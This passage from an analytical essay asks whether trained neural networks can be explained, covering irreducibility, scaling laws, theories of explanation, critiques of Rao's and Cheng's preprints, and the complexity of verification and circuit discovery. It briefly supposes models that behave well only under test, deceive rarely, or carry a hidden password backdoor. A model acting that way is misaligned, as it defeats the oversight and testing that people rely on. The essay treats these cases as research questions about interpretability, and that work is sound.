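Park's main source is a paper on the limits of prediction in ecology by Brian Beckage and colleagues. They treat changes in an ecosystem as a computation that no simplified model can bypass. They give three causes of this irreducibility: nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species, ecological communities are complex, and organisms can create new conditions, such as niches. This is why ecologists find it hard to predict the effects of an invasive species. Park expects all three causes to apply to an advanced AI system and its environment.

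On this view, researchers have to predict the combined system of agent and environment, and a complete record of the agent's internal activity leaves out the environment. Park argues that even if researchers could specify the environment fully, the most efficient way to learn what the agent will do in it would be to run the agent there.

Park offers the Human Brain Project as a warning. This European research programme, which he says cost $1.6 billion, set out to simulate the human brain from neurons up. Hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted it, and Park says it failed because irreducibility put a hard limit on what it could achieve. He fears that Anthropic's plan to interpret large models circuit by circuit will fail in the same way.

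Beckage and colleagues point out that the mix of species in a whole forest is roughly predictable, even though nobody can say which tree will fill a particular gap. Park similarly thinks that coarse models can make reliable predictions in unfamiliar conditions if they start from roughly correct principles. Such models usually predict only the direction of an effect or the general shape of a relationship. The biologist Ronald Fisher's argument that most species should produce equal numbers of males and females is a rare case where the prediction is an exact number, and it covers only one trait. For AI, Park therefore recommends simple safety plans, such as limiting the actions a system can take, over plans that rely on reading its internals. He grants that a detailed causal understanding may be possible with enough time and computation, but argues that it will come too slowly.

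The brain project is weak support for this. Irreducibility would prevent people from predicting a brain without simulating it, but the project was trying to simulate it. If a simulation fails, it is more likely because people knew too little about the brain's parts and connections. The newspaper report that Park quotes does not mention irreducibility. Its critics objected that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour, and that a larger simulation was premature. Neural networks don't require building such a simulation, since anyone who has the weights can run the network itself.

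### What the replies establish

Commenters on Park's essay raised most of the standard objections, and he answered many of them. The first commenter, whom Park calls Erik, agrees that nobody will predict an advanced system's behaviour in detail without running it, but thinks researchers might use fine details to make coarse predictions. For example, they might find a computation that checks whether the model is still in a test environment, change its result, and see the model start to behave badly. Erik calls this picture unrealistically optimistic but says Park's argument doesn't rule it out.

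Erik's other example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar board games. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Someone who learned from a network's internals that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to winning positions could guess, before it had played a game, that it would be good at chess.

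The example shows that an outcome can be much easier to predict than the path to it. But chess has fixed rules and a known goal, and most people expect AlphaZero to win because of its record, not its internals. Predicting from a record is close to the coarse, behavioural modelling that Park recommends. He replied that researchers would have to be extremely lucky to extract such facts from a large model quickly, and that carefully contained experiments would be more efficient. Erik answered that experiments can also mislead, because a model that is waiting for a chance to betray its developers will behave well in a test unless they fool it.

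A commenter named Beth argued that Park's reasoning proves too much. She said that if irreducibility means no simplified model makes useful predictions, then people aren't irreducible, since we can predict a great deal about someone from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed completely and said his main point was that it is hard to find out a person's intentions from access to their brain alone.

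Irreducibility was supposed to mean that no simple predictor exists, but Park now accepts that one does and doubts only that researchers can find it among billions of internal quantities. Park may well be right, but this is a claim about how hard the search is. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition helps show what a successful search would have to find. "Honest" works as a coarse variable only if all the internal states that count as honest lead to honest behaviour in the situations of interest, however much they differ otherwise. If some lead to deception because of a detail the label leaves out, the label is not a reliable predictor.

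Another commenter objected that calling systems reducible or irreducible treats predictability as a yes-or-no property, when it is a matter of degree. The commenter also pointed out that Park sometimes asks for predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions and sometimes for predictions that are guaranteed to. Hardly any science outside fundamental physics offers that guarantee. Chemistry often makes good predictions in new conditions and ecology often doesn't. The study of networks could end up like either, since networks are very complicated but experiments on them are easy to repeat. Park did not reply to this comment in the discussion.

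The objection is fair, given how Park uses the word. In Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, irreducibility is a yes-or-no property, but it concerns exact results as the number of steps grows without limit. An engineer can't use it to determine how accurate a rough forecast of the next thousand steps can be.

Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, listed reasons networks should be easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's exact wiring, training procedure and training data. They can read every weight and every unit's activity perfectly, change any of them, and repeat the experiment on identical copies. A neuroscientist may train mice for months and then record noisy signals from a tiny fraction of their neurons. Park had anticipated this argument and thinks better access will only moderately speed up progress, because it doesn't remove irreducibility. But if the obstacle is finding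 the right variables, as Park told Beth, then easy and exact experiments address it directly.

Park made his best argument in reply to Esben, who had pointed out that interpretability research already studies features rather than single units. Park said researchers can confirm what they learn from a model's internals only in environments they have tested. A model might behave differently in a world where someone has broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, and no developer can set up that test today. He compared this with how scientists learned that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a direct drive to maximize surviving descendants. They learned it almost entirely from behaviour, such as what people do when birth control is available, and they still know little about how genes produce the drive.

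This is a serious limit, but it comes from missing information and would exist without irreducibility. Rule 90 has a very efficient shortcut, but nobody can compute a cell in row 1,000,000 without knowing the 128 first-row cells it depends on. The limit also applies to Park's preferred method, since a developer can't run a model in an environment that doesn't exist yet. Reading the internals may even have an advantage here, because someone who understands a mechanism can predict what it would do on inputs that nobody has tried. OpenAI researchers did this on a small scale when they predicted from a circuit that their sparse model would mishandle long nested lists. A mistake about brackets is far simpler than deception, so this shows only that such predictions are possible.

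### Laws of large networks

Beren also hoped for a theory of networks like statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of a gas from averages over its molecules. Park doubted that averaging would be enough. Following Beckage and colleagues, he argued that an ecosystem has too few parts and too many local interactions between them for the details to average out, and he expected the same of networks.

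In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect results that they see as the beginnings of a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They consider a theory that follows the individual weights of a practical network all but hopeless, and instead look for laws that govern aggregate quantities. They prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case.

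The best-known examples are *scaling laws*. Within one family of network designs, the loss on new data falls in a regular way as developers increase the computation used for training, the amount of data or the size of the network. For computation C, the law has roughly the form

loss = A × C^(−α),

where A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Suppose that α is 0.05. Ten times as much computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the next tenfold increase does so again. If the loss was 4.00 at first, it falls to 3.57 and then to 3.18. A developer can measure the first two values on small, cheap runs and predict the third before paying for the large one.

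Such a forecast skips an enormous amount of computation, so it is a predictive shortcut for one number, but it is purely empirical. Simon and colleagues report that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Some proposed explanations are based on structure in the data, while in others the network's design and the training method also contribute. Nobody can yet use theory to reliably calculate the exponent in advance for realistic networks, and Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem.

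Another regularity concerns how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along one direction is about ½cx², where x is the distance from the bottom and c measures the curvature. The slope there is cx, so with step size η the gradient descent rule gives

new x = x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x.

If c is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. With a step size of 0.01, the limit 2/η is 200. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there, and training did not break down. The curvature stops rising because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but why it rises in the first place is still unexplained for realistic networks.

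If theorists remove a network's nonlinear steps, so that each layer only multiplies and adds, they can also solve the equations of training exactly for suitable data and starting weights. In these solutions, the network learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first too.

Other results come from letting the number of units per layer grow towards infinity, much as physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of molecules and then apply it to a real container. The theory then needs to describe only the population of units as a whole. Depending on how the network's output is scaled, the weights either hardly move during training, which makes the mathematics easy but means that the network does not develop new features, or move enough for it to learn features. Developers can use the theory of the second case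 to adjust the settings as a network gets wider, so that they can find a good step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

So averaging works better for networks than Park expected, at least for some quantities, but it is uncertain how widely this holds. Many theorists assume that practical networks approximate infinite ones, but nobody has proved this or even stated it precisely. No general theory yet covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

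### Do these laws concern the right things?

Wolfram compares this kind of collective behaviour to an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. An EEG can show that someone is asleep, but not what they are dreaming about.

His doubt that such regularities reveal how a network processes information is justified for scaling laws. They predict a network's average error but don't explain how it gets answers right, just as a perfect score on modular addition doesn't show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The laws of curvature and step size likewise describe how training proceeds, not what the network learned.

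Research on *representations*, the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce, comes closer to what Wolfram wants. Networks that start from different random weights, and even networks with different designs or training data, often develop similar representations. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that as language models improve, their representations become more like those of models trained on images. In another experiment, researchers gave the same random noise to image generators of different designs, which turned it into nearly identical pictures.

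Wolfram's rule arrays, by contrast, came out different in every run, perhaps because his tasks had so little structure. But the comparison is not quite fair, because he judged his arrays by eye, while these studies compare networks with statistical measures that can find similarities no one would see in the weights. Simon and colleagues warn that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure, and that nobody knows how widely convergence occurs. Two networks could also represent their inputs alike and then use those representations differently.

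In a few cases, theory can predict the mechanism a network learns. Simon and colleagues count modular addition among the problems for which theorists have begun to derive the learned algorithm, and McCracken and colleagues' formula for how many frequencies a network needs is a law about information processing. But researchers already had a full mathematical description of modular addition.

Wolfram predicts in his essay that machine learning will not have a general science of the traditional, mathematical kind. Simon and colleagues predict the opposite in their paper's title, and the laws they describe already make his prediction look too sweeping. The two sides are closer on the question of what a particular network is doing. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own", and they leave those questions to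 interpretability researchers, much as physicists leave the study of organs to biologists. They hope to give interpretability firmer foundations, starting with a mathematical definition of a feature, which does not yet exist.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If a model deceived its users in one conversation out of a million and was otherwise unchanged, its average loss would be almost exactly the same, so a scaling law that predicted the loss perfectly would not reveal the deception.

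## Does the lack of a shortcut rule out an explanation?

A scaling law can predict a language model's average error without explaining how the model gets anything right. Conversely, people can explain how a system works and still have to run it to learn the outcome. Wolfram infers from the lack of a predictive shortcut that trained networks have no general human-level explanation. This assumes that a system can be explained only if its outcome can be predicted without running it, and Rule 110 is a clear counterexample.

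### Rule 110 explained through its collisions

Cook's *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* proved Wolfram's 1985 conjecture that rule 110 is universal. Cook's explanation is mostly about gliders, which are small travelling patterns, and what happens when they collide. Wolfram Science's *The rule 110 cellular automaton*, a page of Wolfram's book, explains the automaton the same way, with a diagram in which each line represents one glider.

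The gliders imitate a cyclic tag system, with its string of Ys and Ns and its fixed list of additions. In rule 110, the letters are groups of gliders that stay in place. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* points out that they stand in reverse order, with the first letter on the right. The list items arrive from the right, separated by groups of gliders that Cook calls leaders. One step then goes like this:

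1. A leader hits the first letter. A Y produces an "acceptor" and an N produces a "rejector", both of which travel to the right. The collision also gives off a pair of stray gliders that travel to the left.
2. The acceptor or rejector runs through the next list item. An acceptor turns the item into moving letters, and a rejector deletes it.
3. Moving letters travel left through the rest of the string until they meet an "ossifier", a group of gliders coming from the left, which fixes them in place at the end of the string.
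4. The acceptor or rejector reaches the next leader and prepares it to read the next letter.

The gliders have to collide in the right way every time. Cook shows that this depends only on the spacing between them, counted in repeats of the background pattern. Only the remainder when the spacing is divided by 4 matters for some collisions, and by 6 for others, because the gliders from the right go through a repeating cycle of shapes.

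This reduces some questions about the automaton to arithmetic. Suppose a rejector deletes a list item with c letters. The stray gliders from the next collision must pass through the ossifiers without effect, which they do only if

4 + 1 + 5(2c − 1) + 2 + 5 + 5 = 10c + 12

is a multiple of 6. This holds only when c is a multiple of 3. The next leader must also hit its letter at the right spacing, which requires 6c + 1 to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so c must be even. Any item that the system might reject therefore needs a length that is a multiple of 6. An item with 1,000 letters would break the computation and one with 1,002 would not, and nobody has to run the automaton to know this.

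The account also shows what would have happened with different parts. Three kinds of collision between a moving glider and an ossifier produce a fixed letter, but only one works in the construction. With one of the others, the total above is odd for every c, so it can never be a multiple of 6. Cook's first design, from February 1994, had this fault, and he corrected it within weeks.

When the imitated Turing machine halts, the string stops growing. An ossifier then eventually hits a fixed letter instead of a moving one, and the collision produces a glider that appears at no other time. Cook therefore explains exactly which event marks the end of the computation and why, but there is no general way to tell in advance whether it will occur.

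Richard (2008) later proved the same result with a general theory of particles and collisions. Richard writes that Cook lacked such a theory and so had to use long and complex combinatorial arguments. The later proof improved the explanation without making rule 110 any easier to predict.

A defender of Wolfram could answer that Cook can explain these starting rows because he designed them. Nobody has a comparable account of everything rule 110 does from a random row, and nobody designs the weights of a trained network. This objection is fair, but it means that the obstacle is the lack of a design rather than the lack of a shortcut. A system nobody designed can still be explained, since researchers worked out the algorithm of the network that adds modulo 113.

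### Good guesses from a model that explains nothing

Developers of language models often use a small model to predict what a large one will write, because the small model needs less compute. In this method, called *speculative decoding*, the small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, which is possible because a transformer processes every position at once. A program keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first one that fails the check. The checking rule ensures that the final text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

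The acceptance rate is the share of guesses that pass. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues sped up a translation model with 11 billion weights by using a draft model with 77 million. When the large model always chose its most probable token, it accepted about 75% of the guesses. Even a table of which token tends to follow which had an acceptance rate of about 20%. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model accepted 85% to 90% of guesses at the token after next. Those guesses came from an extra module that uses the main model's internal activity, not from an independent model.

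Both reports are about speed and draw no conclusions about explanation. One can infer from their figures that a large model's next token can often be predicted with a small fraction of the computation, and that the prediction does not explain why the model produced that token. The draft model is itself a network with millions of unexplained weights. Many of its correct guesses are probably easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, which any competent language model would predict correctly.

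A high acceptance rate also doesn't provide a shortcut through a long text. If each guess independently had an 85% chance of being right, the chance of getting 20 in a row right would be about 4%. The method works because the large model keeps correcting the draft.

*Distillation* goes further by training a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". But even a perfect imitation would not explain the teacher. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both got every sum modulo 59 right, so each predicts the other's answers perfectly, although they use different methods. The Pizza network's method therefore does not explain the Clock network. A student may be easier to study because it is smaller, but researchers would have to test whether what they found in it also holds for the teacher.

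### What an explanation has to provide

Philosophers disagree about what makes something an explanation, and irreducibility threatens some of their accounts more than others. Rule 30 is a useful test because people can ask both how it works and why the millionth cell in its centre column has the colour it has.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that an explanation derives an event from general laws and starting conditions, and so shows that the event was to be expected. On this view, a good explanation could have served as a prediction if given before the event. This account ties explanation to prediction more closely than any other here, but it doesn't limit the derivation's length. For the millionth cell, the law is the rule's eight entries, the starting condition is one black cell, and the derivation may take a trillion updates. The account also has a well-known flaw. A falling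 barometer lets people expect a storm without explaining it, because the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

Accounts based on *mechanism* deal with this by requiring an explanation to give causes: which parts a system has, how they fit together and how they produce the result. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Cook's explanation of rule 110 is of this kind. Irreducibility can make the chain very long, but a person can still understand it if the same few kinds of link recur.

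On another view, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation has to show how the result would have changed if something else had been different. Ablations and other interventions in interpretability research provide answers of this type. Irreducibility can make these answers harder to get, but it doesn't rule them out. Running rule 30 twice, with and without a change to one cell in the first row, shows how that change affects a cell a million steps later, though there may be no faster way to find out and no short summary of what all such changes do.

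The philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that explanations unify by covering many facts with few patterns. By this standard, rule 30's eight entries are an excellent explanation because they cover every cell in every row, and irreducibility does not count against them.

A last group of accounts treats understanding as *compression*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, for whom people understand a set of observations if they have a shorter form from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. An irreducible process can be extremely compressible, as rule 30 is, so irreducibility alone doesn't prevent understanding in this sense, though incompressibility would. If the person must also be able to unpack the short form with a reasonable amount of work, then running time matters too, and rule 30 doesn't meet that requirement.

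Irreducibility is thus mainly a problem for those who want a shortcut to a particular distant outcome, which is often a reasonable thing to want. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after a week of work, and the customer asks why. The full answer may be a chain of millions of tokens that nobody can shorten. But someone investigating afterward doesn't need to predict anything. She can search the record of the run for the message or mistake that led to the deletion, then rerun the last part with it removed. If the agent then leaves the files alone, she has an explanation, even though it wouldn't have helped anyone forecast the deletion a week earlier.

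### The recipe and the result

In their 2019 essay *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggest looking for the explanation in how a network is set up and trained rather than in the finished network. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They connect understanding with compact description. The trained weights may have no compact description, but the network's objective, architecture and learning rule are easy to state. By analogy, they conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn are much easier to understand than the brains that result.

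This resembles Wolfram's picture of simple rules that produce complicated results, but it concerns the length of a description rather than the time a computation takes. People can still use the recipe to explain facts about whole classes of networks, and sometimes the mechanism one network ends up with. For instance, the network that adds modulo 113 lost its memorised answers during training because weight decay favoured smaller weights.

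Nobody can tell from the recipe alone what a particular network has learned. The hundred lines leave out the training images, so the same code could produce a network that distinguishes dog breeds or one that finds tumours. Adding the training data and the random starting weights makes the description complete, because running it again would produce the same network. For modular addition, the complete description could fit on a page or two, since a few lines of code can generate the sums and the random numbers. That is far shorter than a list of the network's weights, of which there are about 226,000, but it reveals nothing about the circles the network uses. For a large language model, the complete description wouldn't even be shorter, since the training text usually takes up more space than the weights.

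Whether a trained network has a compact description is an empirical question, and the answer differs between networks. The modular addition network has one. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object may not, because no short formula describes what a cat looks like.

### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. Their *Explanatory View* is that a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They argue that a network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have learned some regularity from its training data, and that regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise their examples but never learn to generalise. They use the term *ur-explanation* for the ideal account of a network in terms of the structure it has learned.

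This means that interpretability researchers' explanations can be right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the network's activity, layer by layer. A distilled student network can be behaviourally faithful but have quite different intermediate results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also deny that compression alone is enough for an explanation, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

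The argument from generalisation shows that the network has structure, but not that the structure is simple. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, does arithmetic with many narrow heuristics, and these also work on sums it has not seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept in a footnote that networks may memorise some answers or use faulty heuristics. They also argue that the ur-explanation is unique, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of competing circuit interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found in networks that compute XOR.

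Their definition of mechanistic interpretability covers only the network, not the system that developers build around it. They expect explanations of the network to fall short when a system runs it many times, gives it tools or combines several models. Irreducibility is also most likely to arise in such systems.

Even if every network contains an explanation, people may be unable to understand it. A network might depend on *alien concepts*, which nobody can translate into human terms. In their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence (the strong form) or most of it (the weak form). An intelligence is suitable if it has implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. They regard the weak form as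 a precondition for interpretability research, so a disproof of it should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

They say that they offer no arguments for the conjecture's truth, but they do give an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Just as any general-purpose computer can run the programs of any other, some minds might be able to understand any mind of the same class. People are slower than machines and have less memory, but they could make up for this with enough time, memory aids and "good, concise explanations".

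The analogy gives the conjecture little support. The universality of computers guarantees that one machine can carry out another's steps, and Wolfram already grants that people can trace every step of a network. Someone could work through a forward pass by hand without understanding it. The dispute is over whether concise explanations exist, and the analogy depends on their existence. Irreducibility does not refute the conjecture, though, since people understand Cook's account of rule 110. Alien concepts would be a more direct threat, and a network could have them even if its outputs were easy to predict.

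### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to prove that short explanations must fail. The paper's main result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that any explanation significantly simpler than a model gives a different output from the model for at least one input. Rao's paper is a preprint, released before peer review, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi's appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

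Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g, with the same kinds of input and output, that approximates f and that people can interpret. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and g counts as interpretable if K(g) is below a chosen limit. The theorem says that for some constant c,

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

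If f and g agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. This proof is correct and doesn't need the constant, but it shows little more than that two functions with different complexities are different functions.

The theorem doesn't establish how complex any real network is, because K(f) is not the number of weights. The billion-weight network that computes parity, for example, has a very low K(f). For the modular addition network, K(f) is at most about the length of the training code that would reproduce it. As Rao notes, nobody can compute K in general, so the theorem can't be used to find the length of the shortest perfect description of a given language model.

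It also guarantees just one wrong answer. A counting argument gives a little more. Suppose the inputs have 30 bits, the outputs are 0 or 1, and g is wrong on m inputs. A program for f can then consist of the program for g and a list of the m exceptions, at 30 bits each. So K(f) is at most about K(g) + 30m, and if K(f) exceeds K(g) by 30,000 bits, g must be wrong on at least about 1,000 inputs, or one in a million.

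For a language model, the guaranteed share of errors is far smaller. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15,600 bits to write down. Even if the explanation were ten billion bits shorter than the model, it would need to be wrong on only about 640,000 texts out of roughly 10^4699. A real explanation would no doubt be wrong far more often, but showing that would require evidence about the model.

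The theorem doesn't determine which inputs the explanation gets wrong. They could be gibberish that nobody would type, or they could include a secret password that makes an otherwise harmless model help with an attack. Adding such a password makes K(f) only slightly larger, so a short explanation that leaves it out can be almost perfect on average and still miss the harmful behavior.

Rao makes several stronger claims, and some of them are false:

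- Rao states that a simpler explanation must also have some *average* error over the inputs that occur in practice. This fails if some inputs never occur. If a network computes parity except on one arbitrary input that nobody ever uses, "it computes parity" is simpler than the network and has an average error of zero.
- For a function whose answers come from coin tosses, Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But a program could store three-quarters of the table and answer 0 for the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining quarter, or an eighth of all inputs. The proof underestimates how many possible explanations there are, and it works only for those shorter than about 18% of the table.
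- Rao concludes that for smooth functions, the length of an explanation has to grow exponentially with the number of input variables. One of the two theorems behind this gives only an upper limit, which shows that such a length is enough, not that it is necessary. The other claims a minimum error for every smooth function, but a function that simply returns its first input is a counterexample, because a one-line program reproduces it exactly.

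Even after these mistakes are corrected, coin-toss functions have no short explanation, but a network that has learned anything general is not a coin-toss function. Rao also claims that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The Complexity Gap Theorem alone can't support this, because it guarantees only one wrong answer among all possible inputs, which is negligible by most standards.

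Useful explanations are rarely exact. Newton's theory of gravity gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 seconds of arc per century, yet astronomers used it to predict where to find Neptune. The explanation of the modular addition network is approximate too, and compact proofs can be useful without guaranteeing a network's full accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". How much precision people need depends on whether they want to steer a model roughly or certify that it is safe.

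Rao's definition of an explanation is another problem. It requires g to match the model's outputs and have a short program, but not to describe how the model works. A small enough draft model would qualify. The shortest program that computes f would also qualify, although it would probably be unreadable, because any pattern left in it could be used to shorten it further. The theorem is therefore about imitating a model, which is possible without explaining it.

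### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplained ones?

In the preprint *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) cites the theorem as related work and argues for a stronger claim, that the valuable part of a large language model (LLM) is exactly the part that nobody can capture in readable rules.

Cheng derives this from the history of expert systems, not from the theorem or from irreducibility. These programs, popular in the 1980s, applied IF-THEN rules that engineers had collected from human experts. Cheng argues that a set of readable rules that completely described a language model would amount to an expert system, and that no such set can exist because expert systems are weaker than language models.

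The mistake is in the step about expert systems. The expert systems people built were weaker than today's language models, but nobody has built a rule set that fully describes a language model, and by assumption it would be exactly as capable as the model. The same mistake could have led someone in 1985 to conclude that no program with readable rules could ever beat the world chess champion, because none had come close. IBM's Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote its rules and search method, beat the champion in 1997.

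The history supports a weaker claim, that experts could not put much of their skill into words. Engineers did find this, and Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". But an interpretability researcher doesn't depend on what an expert can say, because she can read every weight and test every part of the network.

The modular addition network is a counterexample to the claim that a network's valuable abilities are the unexplained ones. Its valuable ability is answering sums that were not in its training data, and the circular algorithm explains how it does this.

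Cheng also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a language model could not explain itself. The theorem limits which statements a formal system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a system from containing a full description of itself. Some programs, for example, print their own code. A further argument is that human language and logic are discrete while networks are continuous, so some information is always lost. But a finite formula can describe a continuous object exactly, as the equation for a circle does.

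In the preprint, Cheng still recommends using interpretability research to narrow the most dangerous blind spots and to understand local causes. Cheng also advises developers to rely on restricted permissions instead of trusting a model's good intentions. A developer who can't explain a model has reason to follow this advice whether an explanation is impossible or just hasn't been found yet.

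## How hard is it to find and check an explanation?

Even if a network runs in a fraction of a second, no one knows how to answer some questions about it in a reasonable time. One run gives the output for one input. Someone who wants to explain or certify the network may need to know something about its output for every possible input, or to find the smallest part of it that does a particular job. Researchers have proved that both tasks can be extremely hard, and their proofs don't depend on whether the network has a predictive shortcut.

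The proofs use a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is evidence that the puzzle has a solution, and it is easy to check even though it is hard to find. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves them, but nobody has proved it.

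### Checking every input

The small network for rule 90's update shows where the difficulty comes from. Its unit A computes L + R, its unit B computes L + R − 1 and replaces negative values with zero, and the output is A − 2B. Suppose that L and R can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and someone asks whether the output can ever exceed 1. Nobody can try every pair of numbers, but two cases cover them all:

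- If L + R is at most 1, then B is 0. The output is L + R, which is at most 1.
- If L + R is more than 1, then B is L + R − 1. The output is 2 − (L + R), which is less than 1.

A *ReLU* is a unit that replaces negative values with zero. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of cases to consider, so ten of them give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. Within each case the network only multiplies and adds, so a computer can find its largest output quickly, but there can be too many cases to check one by one.

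In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input within given limits makes a ReLU network produce an output within given limits is NP-complete. ReLU networks can carry out logic, so one could check whether a filled-in Sudoku grid is correct. Finding an input that the network classifies as correct would then mean solving the puzzle. Katz's team also wrote a program that delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, so some practical cases can be solved despite the worst-case result.

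Narrower questions are easier to answer. If L stays between 0.1 and 0.3 and R between 0.2 and 0.4, then L + R is never more than 0.7, so unit B is always 0 and there is only one case to check. Verification programs therefore work best when they only have to check small changes to a single input, such as slight noise in a photograph.

By 2026 researchers were also applying these programs to explanations. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that Hadad and colleagues used network verification to certify that a given circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. The guarantee still covers only inputs close to the original.

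### Finding the smallest circuit

Verification means checking whether a given claim is true, but an interpretability researcher usually has to find the claim first. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard finding one is for networks made of ordinary layers without attention. Transformers contain such layers, so the results also matter for them.

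A circuit here is any set of units, together with the connections between them. Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, and C(x) for the circuit's output when the rest of the network is gone. Three of the problems they define are:

| Problem | Given | Find | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small circuit for one input | M, x and a limit u | A circuit C of at most u units with C(x) = M(x) | NP-complete |
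| Small circuit for all inputs | M and a limit u | A circuit C of at most u units with C(x) = M(x) for every x | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Circuit with a known breaking point | M and x | A circuit C with C(x) = M(x), and a unit in C whose removal changes C's output | Polynomial time |

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, sketches a proof that shows why even one input can be hard. The proof takes a well-known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a group of people contains k who are all friends with one another, and turns it into a question about circuits.

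The network has an input unit, one unit for each person, one for each friendship and an output unit. The weights can be set so that a friendship unit is active only if the units for both friends are present, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship units are active, which is the number of friendships among k people who are all friends with one another. For k = 20, the output needs 190 active friendship units. A circuit of 212 units has room for the input, the output, 190 friendships and just 20 people, so it can work only if those 20 people are all friends with one another. Finding such a circuit therefore means finding 20 such people, which may take an enormous search in a large group.

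The network is easy to explain, however. It counts friendships and outputs 1 if there are at least 190. Anyone can run it quickly and understand it completely, yet finding its smallest working part is NP-hard. The theorem concerns one demanding standard for an explanation, that it use as few units as possible, so it does not show that hard networks can't be explained.

Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still. A computer can check a circuit proposed for one input by running the circuit and the network once each, but a circuit for all inputs must be checked on every input, which can itself be intractable. The problem of finding one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

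Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful in tests and then fail on other kinds of input. The tests cover a limited set of inputs, and agreement on that set is much easier to achieve than agreement on all inputs. The examples researchers choose also affect which circuit they find. *Certified Circuits* cites evidence that the circuits found by one common method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

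### Does a smaller or rougher goal help?

A problem that is hard in general may be easy when some quantity is small. Suppose a network has 100,000 units and the circuit we want to find has ten. A method that took 2^10 × 100,000 steps would need only about 100 million, because only the circuit's size is in the exponent. Trying every set of ten units would take about 3 × 10^43 attempts.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture holds, no fast method exists for finding small circuits in a neural network. Limiting the network's depth or the size of its weights doesn't make a fast method possible. So a shallow network can be hard to search, even though it has too few sequential steps to be irreducible.

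Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time approximation method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of units, or one as close to the smallest as the user likes in percentage terms. These results alone don't rule out a method that always gets within, for example, a factor of two.

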